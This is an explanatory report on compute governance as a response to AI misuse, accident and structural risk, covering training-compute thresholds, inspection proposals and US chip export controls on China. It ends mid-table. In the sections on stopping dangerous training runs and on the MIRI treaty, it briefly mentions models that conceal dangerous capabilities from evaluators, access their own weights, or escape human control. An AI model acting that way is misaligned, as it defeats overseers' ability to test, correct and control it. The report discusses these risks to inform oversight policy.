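# Compute governance as a remedy for AI misuse, accidents and structural risk

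## What do misuse, accident and structural risk mean, and why govern computing power?

Compute governance means controlling AI chips and large-scale computing to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" is short for computing power. Governments already do this. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train. Advocates have defended such measures as a way to keep dangerous AI from malicious people, prevent accidents, and ease a competition that pushes every developer towards risk. Whether one policy tool can do all three depends on how these kinds of risk differ and on what control over computing power lets a government do.

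### Three kinds of risk

Until 2019, most writers divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, structural risk. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the risk that AI systems cause harm by behaving in ways their makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Structural risk is the risk of harm from the incentives and competition around AI, and it would remain even if any one actor behaved better.

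Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the older categories of misuse and accident cover only the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They leave out earlier causes, and with them many chances to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the railways of 1914 as an example. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking train schedules forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither category covers their role.

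Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished the three by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. For misuse, it would be a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and for an accident, an engineer's patience, competence or caution. In both cases, changing one agent would substantially reduce the risk, but structural risk would stay about the same whichever single agent changed. They compared structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may help more than asking who set off the slide.

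In this account, AI and its surroundings influence each other. AI can change the situation in which states and firms act. For example, if better data analysis let one state find another's missile submarines, the second might feel pressed to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The situation can also change how people build AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He expected the United States to adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed, a pressure that more careful engineers would not remove.

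Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that structural risks often call for collective rules. They wrote that the parties to such rules must understand the problem in roughly the same way and agree on what to forbid. The parties also need technology to check who is complying, and enough political power to make a threat of punishment believable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not discuss computing power, but of these needs, control over AI chips could most clearly help with checking compliance.

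### The Uber crash

Their main example was a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a purely technical accident. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected the victim in time, and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared frequent braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

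Nine months after that article, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a more complicated account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar did detect the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded the record of her movement at each switch, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back the brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do out of concern about false alarms, and did not alert the operator during that time. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

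The board named the safety operator, who was looking at her phone in the driver's seat, as the probable cause. If she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, which the board traced to a weak safety culture, and Arizona's thin oversight. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

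The case supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe less clearly than they suggested. One attentive operator would probably have saved the pedestrian, which by their own test makes this death an accident, and the NTSB did not list competition between car makers as a cause. Their point still holds for the risk as a whole, because if a company tests on public roads under pressure to show progress and with little supervision, an operator's lapse will sooner or later cause a crash. The remedies address both the individual case and the wider risk. The NTSB told Uber to complete a safety management system, but it also told Arizona to vet each company's safety plan before granting a testing permit and the federal regulator to make safety self-assessments compulsory. The duties that bind every company are the ones that change the situation, since complying with them does not put a firm at a disadvantage to less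 careful rivals.

### Where the categories blur

The AI researcher David Krueger criticized the older division of AI risk into accident and misuse in a much-discussed forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). He argued that most existential risk from AI (the "x-risk" of his title, meaning risk to humanity's survival) is structural in the way that climate change is. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he wrote, but many people will accept some chance of it in exchange for a large personal benefit. Calling the result an accident, he argued, makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses the developers, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended harm. He later added that he objected less to the two words than to treating them as a complete list.

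In the replies, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took the words to imply the opposite about blame. He said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still hold Boeing responsible, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or company did wrong. Krueger granted the point but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful. He argued that incentives will keep pushing developers towards less care, which in effect applies the same counterfactual test to a whole industry.

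*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an earlier post that Krueger linked to, written in collaboration with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, makes much of this dispute less sharp. It treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so the categories overlap. For example, researchers may publish a language model because their careers reward publication, and a stranger may then use it to spread disinformation. The harm is misuse, but it also has a structural cause. On this view it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much of a given risk would disappear if the incentives changed. This seems the most usable version of the idea. A policy's framing, meaning the kind of risk it is said to address, then identifies the cause the policy is supposed to change, and two policies with different framings may aim to prevent the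 same disaster.

Misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, usually counts as an accident risk. In replies to Krueger, Steven Byrnes and Rob Bensinger defended this classification, arguing that what matters is whether the developers wanted the outcome. Bensinger even included the case of a would-be dictator who loses control of his own system, since his wishes no longer affect what happens. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind (2025), divide the risks more finely into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. In Fortune's (2025) summary of this scheme, misalignment means that a system develops unintended harmful behaviour, while ordinary mistakes are unexpected failures caused by flaws in design or training. The broader sense of accident risk covers both, including a misaligned system that escapes human control.

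### What compute is and how to count it

The three technical ingredients of an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. The compute comes from AI chips, which are high-end processors built for data centres. Many descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which researchers began to use for AI around 2010. During training, thousands of these chips process a large amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computing for each answer, but the total is large when there are millions of users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI computing already went to running models.

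The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A simple product gives the training compute of a model:

training compute in FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time used × seconds

The third factor allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2023. Together they can perform 10^20 operations per second. At full use they would reach 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. If they do useful work 40% of the time, they need about 29 days. The figures of 10^20 and 10^26 come from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report clusters able to exceed 10^20 operations per second and models trained with more than 10^26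 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates a chip's speed rather than the amount of computation it has performed. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, as does a chip that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips.

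These totals matter to governments because more compute has reliably produced more capable models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. The laws predict specific abilities much less well, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. Developers have responded to the gains by spending more on compute. Sastry and colleagues reported that the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The compute a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

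### Four properties that make compute governable

The case that Sastry and colleagues made for governing compute rests on four properties, which other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 chips that Amazon announced in 2023 would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and would need an industrial building, a power connection and permits. Satellites can see such buildings, although a determined government could hide one underground. It is harder to know what happens inside, because most data centres also do work unrelated to AI and only the operator can tell which customer is doing what.

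Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and while one customer uses a chip, another cannot. By contrast, a published algorithm or dataset can spread easily once released. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Unlike the talent of a research team, compute is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network connections. Very few suppliers make the chips. According to figures that Sastry and colleagues collected, Nvidia had over 90% of the data-centre GPU design market, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips in 2020. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. New entrants need many years and billions of dollars to catch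 up.

Sastry and colleagues rated each ingredient, and the trained model that results, on the four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

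The ratings are the researchers' judgements and some are open to argument, but the contrast between the first and last columns is important for what follows. A trained model is a file, and anyone who downloads or steals a copy can run it on a few chips that a regulator is unlikely to find. Sastry and colleagues therefore argued for acting early, while the developer still needs a large, visible cluster to train the model. Compute governance is less useful against misuse, since a malicious user may need only the copy, and Sastry and colleagues accepted that it works less well on small deployments. It also works poorly on specialised models that need little compute. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, gave the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4.

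### What a government can do with it

Control over compute supports three governing capacities. Sastry and colleagues called them visibility, allocation and enforcement, and acknowledged that they overlap.

Visibility is the ability to see who is building what. Cloud providers could report very large training jobs, or states could keep a common register of AI chips. Heim and colleagues noted that a provider can get some idea of whether a cluster is training a model or serving users without reading its customers' data, because serving users creates constant internet traffic, while training mostly reads data stored on site.

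Allocation means shifting computing power between actors or purposes. A government can, for example, give academics free time on public machines or deny chips to a rival. Heim and colleagues also suggested a large public reserve of compute, which governments could release or withhold to adjust the pace of AI progress across the economy.

Control over computing power can help enforce rules. A provider can cut off a customer who breaks the law. More speculative designs would build limits into the hardware. Chips could be designed to connect at high speed to only a few others, which would prevent them from forming a giant cluster, or a cryptographic lock could let the largest training runs start only when several parties consent. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these ideas would be desirable, and presented them as possibilities that need more study.

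Each of the three capacities can address more than one kind of risk. For example, the power to withhold chips could stop a terrorist, halt a careless laboratory or slow an entire industry. Under the counterfactual test, the reason for using it is to change one person's access in the first case, to make up for one developer's lack of caution in the second, and to change the conditions under which all developers compete in the third. Control over chips does not provide the agreement and political will that a shared slowdown also needs, both of which are on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's list.

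In practice governments and researchers have concentrated on four tools:

- Chip export controls forbid the sale of advanced AI chips, or of the machines that make them, to certain countries or buyers without a licence.
- Know-your-customer (KYC) duties oblige a chip seller or cloud provider to establish who its customer is and, in some designs, what the customer is doing.
- Training-compute thresholds attach legal duties to a model, or to its developer, once training has taken more than a set number of operations, such as 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act.
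- Hardware verification, the least developed of the four, uses technical or physical checks to establish where AI chips are and what they are doing.

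## Who has argued for compute governance under each framing, and do they want the same rule?

Many advocates of compute governance appeal to more than one kind of risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), for example, defends legal thresholds because people could misuse capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and because such models may have unexpected dangerous abilities. Anyone writing a rule to address both risks must still decide whom it covers and what it requires. Those choices are easier to see in arguments that start from a single kind of risk.

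### Misuse: keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious people

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) asks when society should restrict AI capabilities instead of relying on defences and punishment. Its examples of misuse include government repression as well as crime. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict compute, but they also discuss restricting access to finished models, the outputs of those models and the physical materials an attacker needs.

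Anderljung and Hazell analysed misuse as a chain of steps in which someone acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them, harm follows, and others respond. Restricting compute acts at the start of this chain. If a harmful project needs a model too large for ordinary hardware, its organisers must buy or rent specialised chips, and the supplier can refuse them. Many suppliers probably already check customers against the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. Anderljung and Hazell suggested extending these checks to other likely misusers. They added that providers may need to give greater assurances when they supply more compute.

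The argument works only if the harmful project needs scarce compute, and one of Anderljung and Hazell's own examples did not. In 2021 two researchers changed MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules, to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it designed over 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so no cloud provider or chip seller could have intervened. Anderljung and Hazell recommended addressing this danger through controlled online access to drug-discovery models, with filters and logs. They thought that measures outside AI, such as screening orders for chemical synthesis, probably matter even more.

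The supplier must also be able to tell malicious customers from legitimate ones. Anderljung and Hazell called the problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, since nearly every restriction on misuse also hinders good uses, and proposed a ratio for judging it:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

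When the ratio is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents exceeds the value it destroys. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 is malicious and would do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary customer does good. A check stops half of the malicious customers and wrongly turns away 1% of the others, and any refusal ends the customer's project. The ratio is 1/10,000 × 1,000 × (50% ÷ 1%), or 5. If the harm were only 100 times as large, the ratio would be 0.5, and the value destroyed would exceed the harm prevented. These figures are invented, and Anderljung and Hazell called for research to produce real estimates.

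They thought capability restrictions were often blunt, because a supplier knows much less about a customer's plans than an investigator learns afterwards. They favoured them where later defences are weak, the possible harm is very large, and the restriction can single out misuse.

### Accidents: stopping a dangerous training run

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, proposed compute thresholds to prevent what he called a "lab leak" during training. The analogy is to a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory before anyone has decided to release it.

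His outline has two thresholds. Above the lower one, the "frontier threshold", state or international inspectors would have to oversee training runs as they happened. The inspectors could not have any past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would use a fixed share of the run's compute budget to test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, and could pause training if the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place. The developer could appeal. Above the higher "horizon threshold", training would be illegal by default. An exemption would need both a supermajority of an expert board and the unanimous consent of the parties to the rules.

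The reasoning is that a model might gain a dangerous ability during training, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, before its makers expect it. Inspectors who test the model during the run can stop it before it uses that ability. Sastry and colleagues gave another reason not to wait for the public release. A model running only inside a company may have easier access to private code and data, including its own weights, if the company has taken few security precautions.

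This argument assumes that danger grows with the amount of computation, and that tests will reveal it in time. The second assumption seems weaker. Anderljung and Hazell, who also wanted developers to assess dangerous capabilities, warned that nobody should expect these assessments to be fully comprehensive. If the tests miss a dangerous capability, or the model conceals it, the inspectors will let the run continue.

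Dalrymple was more careful about how to count computation. He wanted the total to cover all the computation in a model's history back to before September 2021, including the training of any base model and of any models that generated training data. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the threshold by dividing one large run into several smaller ones, each building on the last. He also proposed adjusting for the precision of the arithmetic, so that a multiplication of 16-bit numbers would count as 1.2 standard operations and one of 8-bit numbers as 1.0.

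He did not dismiss the misuse of smaller models, but he thought that tests of them could safely wait until training had finished, as long as the models' outputs had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. He left licensing developers and users, and tracking chips, to future work, though someone worried about misuse would probably want those measures first.

### Structural risk: slowing every competitor together

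The structural case for compute governance has to be assembled from two works. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for collective rules that states can monitor, and Sastry and colleagues described how control over chips could change the pace of AI progress across the field.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that legislatures, agencies and courts can change the pressures on every firm in a country at once, but that no such authority exists over states. They were somewhat encouraged by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which governments agreed to despite being rivals in other respects.

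Sastry and colleagues discussed two ways of pacing AI, which means deliberately delaying when systems of a given capability are developed. The simpler is a quota on how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year. The quota would raise prices and discourage investment in factories, and it would not let a government choose who receives the chips. The alternative is a reserve run by one or more governments, which would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and then decide how many to sell or lease. It could review the evidence every six months. If progress seemed somewhat too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might fill only half of each order and hold the rest for at least another six months. In the meantime, it could rent out the held chips for work that does not advance AI, such as rendering graphics.

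If the limit binds everyone, a developer that slows down does not fall behind, and safety research and public institutions have more time before the next generation of systems arrives. Sastry and colleagues noted that a slowdown by one company or one group of countries might achieve little, because competitors need not follow. The case for a limit therefore depends on including all the serious rivals and on each being able to verify that the others comply.

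It also depends on developers using the extra time well, and scarcity alone gives them little reason to. Companies with fewer chips would still compete, and one might skip safety tests to get more out of its allowance. The reserve could reduce this temptation because, unlike a simple quota, it could attach conditions to the release of chips. Sastry and colleagues suggested that it might name specific measures of safety and social resilience for laboratories and governments to work on before the next release.

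### One instrument, different settings

The people making these arguments all want to use compute to find or restrain the activity they fear. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but currently the most suitable initial filter for deciding which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny. People can accept such a filter and still disagree about where to set the threshold and what should happen to a developer above it.

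The table is this report's own comparison of the settings each argument favours. An asterisk marks an inference where the writers left the point open.

| Setting | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Customers of chip sellers and cloud providers, above all likely misusers | Anyone who trains a model above the line, however reputable | All competing developers and states together |
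| At what size | Wherever a harmful capability needs scarce compute, with stronger checks on larger amounts | The largest training runs, counting the computation behind earlier models | The total supply of advanced chips |
| What duty follows | Identify customers, and refuse or cut off those likely to do harm | Admit inspectors, allow tests during training, and pause when told to | Stay within a shared limit and prove it to the others* |
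| Who sees the information | The provider and, where needed, the police* | Independent inspectors | Rival governments or a joint body* |
| How the line moves | Down, as harmful capabilities need less compute* | Up slightly every day, and down quickly after a discovery that saves compute | Up or down at regular joint reviews |

The last two rows contain real conflicts. Anderljung and Hazell observed that measures against misuse often work best when their details are not widely known, as with the locations of speed cameras. Rivals in a race, however, need to know the details of the measures that apply to them. Sastry and colleagues recalled the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of the Soviet arsenal pushed the United States to build more missiles. If states are suspicious of each other's data centres, an openly agreed method of monitoring could reassure them, but malicious customers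 could study the same method.

A rule for changing the threshold over time is just as hard to share across framings. Dalrymple wanted his thresholds to rise a little each day so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capabilities. But better methods lower the capability floor, the least compute needed to obtain a given dangerous capability, so more and more models useful to criminals would fall below a rising threshold. Dalrymple also provided for lowering the threshold after discoveries, but this would offset the problem only if the reductions outpaced the daily increases.

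A strict enough rule might satisfy several camps at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. MIRI is concerned with AI systems that escape human control. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the thresholds are low because it is uncertain how much compute a dangerous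 system needs and because algorithms are expected to improve.

Scher and colleagues were mainly worried about misaligned AI, but wrote that others might support a halt because of misuse or geopolitical instability. That is plausible for instability, since their proposed treaty would bind both leading powers. It is less convincing for misuse, because the treaty would preserve access to current AI applications, some of which people already misuse, and would not cover a toxin program on a laptop. By the measure Anderljung and Hazell proposed, the treaty would also have a serious drawback, because it would stop both good and bad projects above its compute limit.

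Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about how long it should last. Scher and colleagues accepted that a halt might last decades, whereas Dean Ball, who signed a 2026 letter on pacing, favours a temporary slowdown, according to a comment of his that Zvi reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* defends restraint as a way to give alignment research more time, so pace matters under the accident framing as well as the structural one.

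Dalrymple has since separated the aims. According to the notes for *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he now considers agreements to slow frontier development unworkable, partly because of China's effort to make its own advanced chips. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict misuse, for instance by keeping the most capable models behind filters instead of publishing their weights. Such an agreement would govern access to finished models and would not require limits on training.

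### What each rule-writer would ask about one rental

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips from a cloud provider for 90 days to train a model. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the customer gets useful work from them 40% of the time. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the training compute is:

20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

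The provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long, but it may not know that the customer uses only 40% of their capacity. At full use, the chips could deliver about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP over the rental. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover this customer if it applied to the computing capacity supplied, but not if it applied to the operations performed in training.

A rule-writer concerned with misuse would require the provider to find out who the customer is, who owns and funds it, whether it appears on a list of restricted organisations, and whether it is passing chips on to others. The customer would have to explain what the model was for, how it would protect the weights from theft, and how it would vet the people who later used the model. The rental of 43.2 million chip-hours would cost about $240 million at the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used in an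 estimate, which excludes a lone criminal but not a government agency or a front company.

Someone who feared an accident would not exempt a customer for having a good reputation. If the law set the frontier threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the run would cross it after about 15 days, but the customer would have to declare its plans before starting so that inspectors could be ready. It would also have to disclose any earlier model it was building on, which the provider's billing records would not show. Under Dalrymple's method of counting, the new training alone would come to about 7 × 10^25 standard operations, and a large base model could push the total past 10^26. If the law reserved 5% of the budget for evaluation, inspectors would have the equivalent of four and a half days on the whole cluster. The provider would have to be able to stop the job if inspectors told it to.

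A rule-writer concerned with the race would care less about this customer than about total compute. The provider would report all its advanced chips to a body that rival states trusted, and the government would show that the cluster fell within the national limit. If the provider had just ordered the 20,000 chips and a reserve was filling only half of each order, it would receive 10,000. The same training run would take 180 days instead of 90, and competitors with new orders would face the same cut. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the customer could not lawfully begin the run, because it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours.

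The demands differ even more if another customer rents only 16 of the same chips. In 90 days at 40% use, those chips would perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the larger run. Dalrymple's inspectors would have no reason to attend, and the rental would barely count toward a limit on the total supply of chips. The rule-writer worried about misuse would still want to know who the customer was.

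## Which risks are the controls on chip exports to China meant to reduce?

Export controls mostly apply to a whole country, whereas rules for renting chips have to distinguish between customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has justified those on China chiefly as a way to limit the Chinese government's ability to build weapons and surveillance systems with AI. US officials also had the separate aim of staying ahead of China. The controls might also reduce the risk of accidents or ease the AI race, but that depends on how the US and China respond, which the rules do not govern.

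### How the controls work

The seller of a controlled chip must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS decides under a published policy, such as a presumption of denial or case-by-case review, so the government can allow or block sales by changing that policy rather than the list of controlled chips.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends first on the chip's performance. The October 2022 rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip of 2020, met both conditions, so Nvidia sold China the A800, nearly the same chip with a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance relative to the chip's area, which stopped makers from escaping the rule by splitting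 a large chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, to fall just outside the new limits.

In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement from China to further groups of countries, to make evasion harder. It also began requiring a licence to send the chips anywhere to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to take delivery. But a Malaysian data centre could still buy the chips and rent them to the same Chinese firm, a gap that the US government moved to close only in November 2026.

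Most of these chips are made in Taiwan. The United States claims authority over them through "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US export law to certain foreign goods produced with US technology, software or tools.

BIS also restricts chipmaking equipment, because a country that can make advanced chips does not need to import them. Equipment makers need licences to sell China certain machines, and US citizens and companies face limits on helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened these limits that December. It covered more foreign-made equipment, including machines with essential components that nobody could produce without US technology. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to stay supplied with data. BIS added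 more companies to the Entity List the same day.

### The H20 and the H200

After a short-lived worldwide licensing scheme in early 2025, the Trump administration turned to controls on individual chips, and in April it required a licence to export the H20 to China. China had by then imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The administration lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited imports of the chip.

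Allowing sales of the H200 was a much larger concession, since the chip performs arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. President Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to US customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped for use in the United States. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

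From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for 3.4 million, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of companies it alleges have Chinese military backing.

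Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. The Chinese government withheld permission for large-scale imports, and in November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The US government had approved these sales, but on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the chips. She did not explain why. Washington never approved sales of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, so Chinese companies could not legally buy the best US chips either.

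### Weapons, repression and the lead

BIS restated its original reasons for the controls in the December 2024 rule. It feared that China would use advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", and to "violate basic human rights through comprehensive surveillance programs". BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) is more specific about the military uses, saying that AI could speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and improve radar, signals intelligence and jamming.

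These are all risks of misuse by a state. Calling this misuse is a political judgement, since Chinese officials would presumably call much of the same activity national defence. But the reasoning follows the form that Anderljung and Hazell described, and the controls have the drawback they warned of. Most Chinese buyers of AI chips run shops, search engines and chat services, and the controls restrict them along with the army. BIS responded by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to ensure that civilian innovations also advance the armed forces. If civilian chips can serve military ends, a seller cannot tell which customers pose a risk by asking what they do.

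The controls do less to limit military and police uses of AI that need little compute than state uses that need compute on a national scale, such as training very large models for cyber operations. Many military and police systems need a small fraction of the compute that a frontier developer uses, and a government that can direct its companies can supply its army first when chips are scarce. A national shortage may therefore affect civilian companies long before it affects a weapons laboratory. One university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

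One reason BIS gave for the 2024 rule differs from the others because it concerns individuals, who could live anywhere and need only a finished model. BIS wrote that models that depend on high-bandwidth memory can "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts to develop WMD" (weapons of mass destruction). Restricting sales to China would help if it kept a Chinese developer from training such a model and publishing the weights, but it would do nothing about models from other countries.

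Three weeks before the first export rule, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, argued that the United States should keep as large a lead as it could in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he rejected the older policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors.

Denying China a capability requires a different limit from staying ahead of China. To stop China developing a particular weapon, controls have to keep its compute below the amount the weapon requires, however much the United States has. Staying ahead depends only on the gap between the two countries, which the United States could also widen by building more data centres at home. The cap on H200 exports is much better suited to preserving a lead than to denying a capability. It was set at half of US shipments,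 so China could have bought more chips every year as American purchases grew.

The wish for an advantage over China can even be a reason to sell it chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 decision by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The hope was that Chinese firms would keep using US-designed chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found little sign of this. They judged that the sales would help Chinese developers through a compute shortage in the short term, but did not appear to be changing China's effort to build its own AI industry from the chips upwards.

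Relative advantage is a position in a contest, not one of the three kinds of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would count the contest as a source of structural risk. Winning it may spare the winner some of the consequences but leave everyone under the same competitive pressure.

None of the reasons BIS recounted in 2024 concerns accident risk. Anyone who defends the controls as a way to reduce that risk has to make the argument separately, and it starts from the assumption that the controls hold China back.

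### How many chips get through

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The number of smuggled chips is hard to establish. A widely used figure is that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) attributed it only to "one estimate".

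It most likely comes from Epoch, which estimated 466,000 chips for those two years. Another candidate is the 452,000 in the estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, whose method appears in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. But that number counts H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's count of actual chips was lower. A third estimate, for 2024 alone, came from CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Epoch set the three side by side, with ranges that each group thought 90% likely to contain the truth:

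| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
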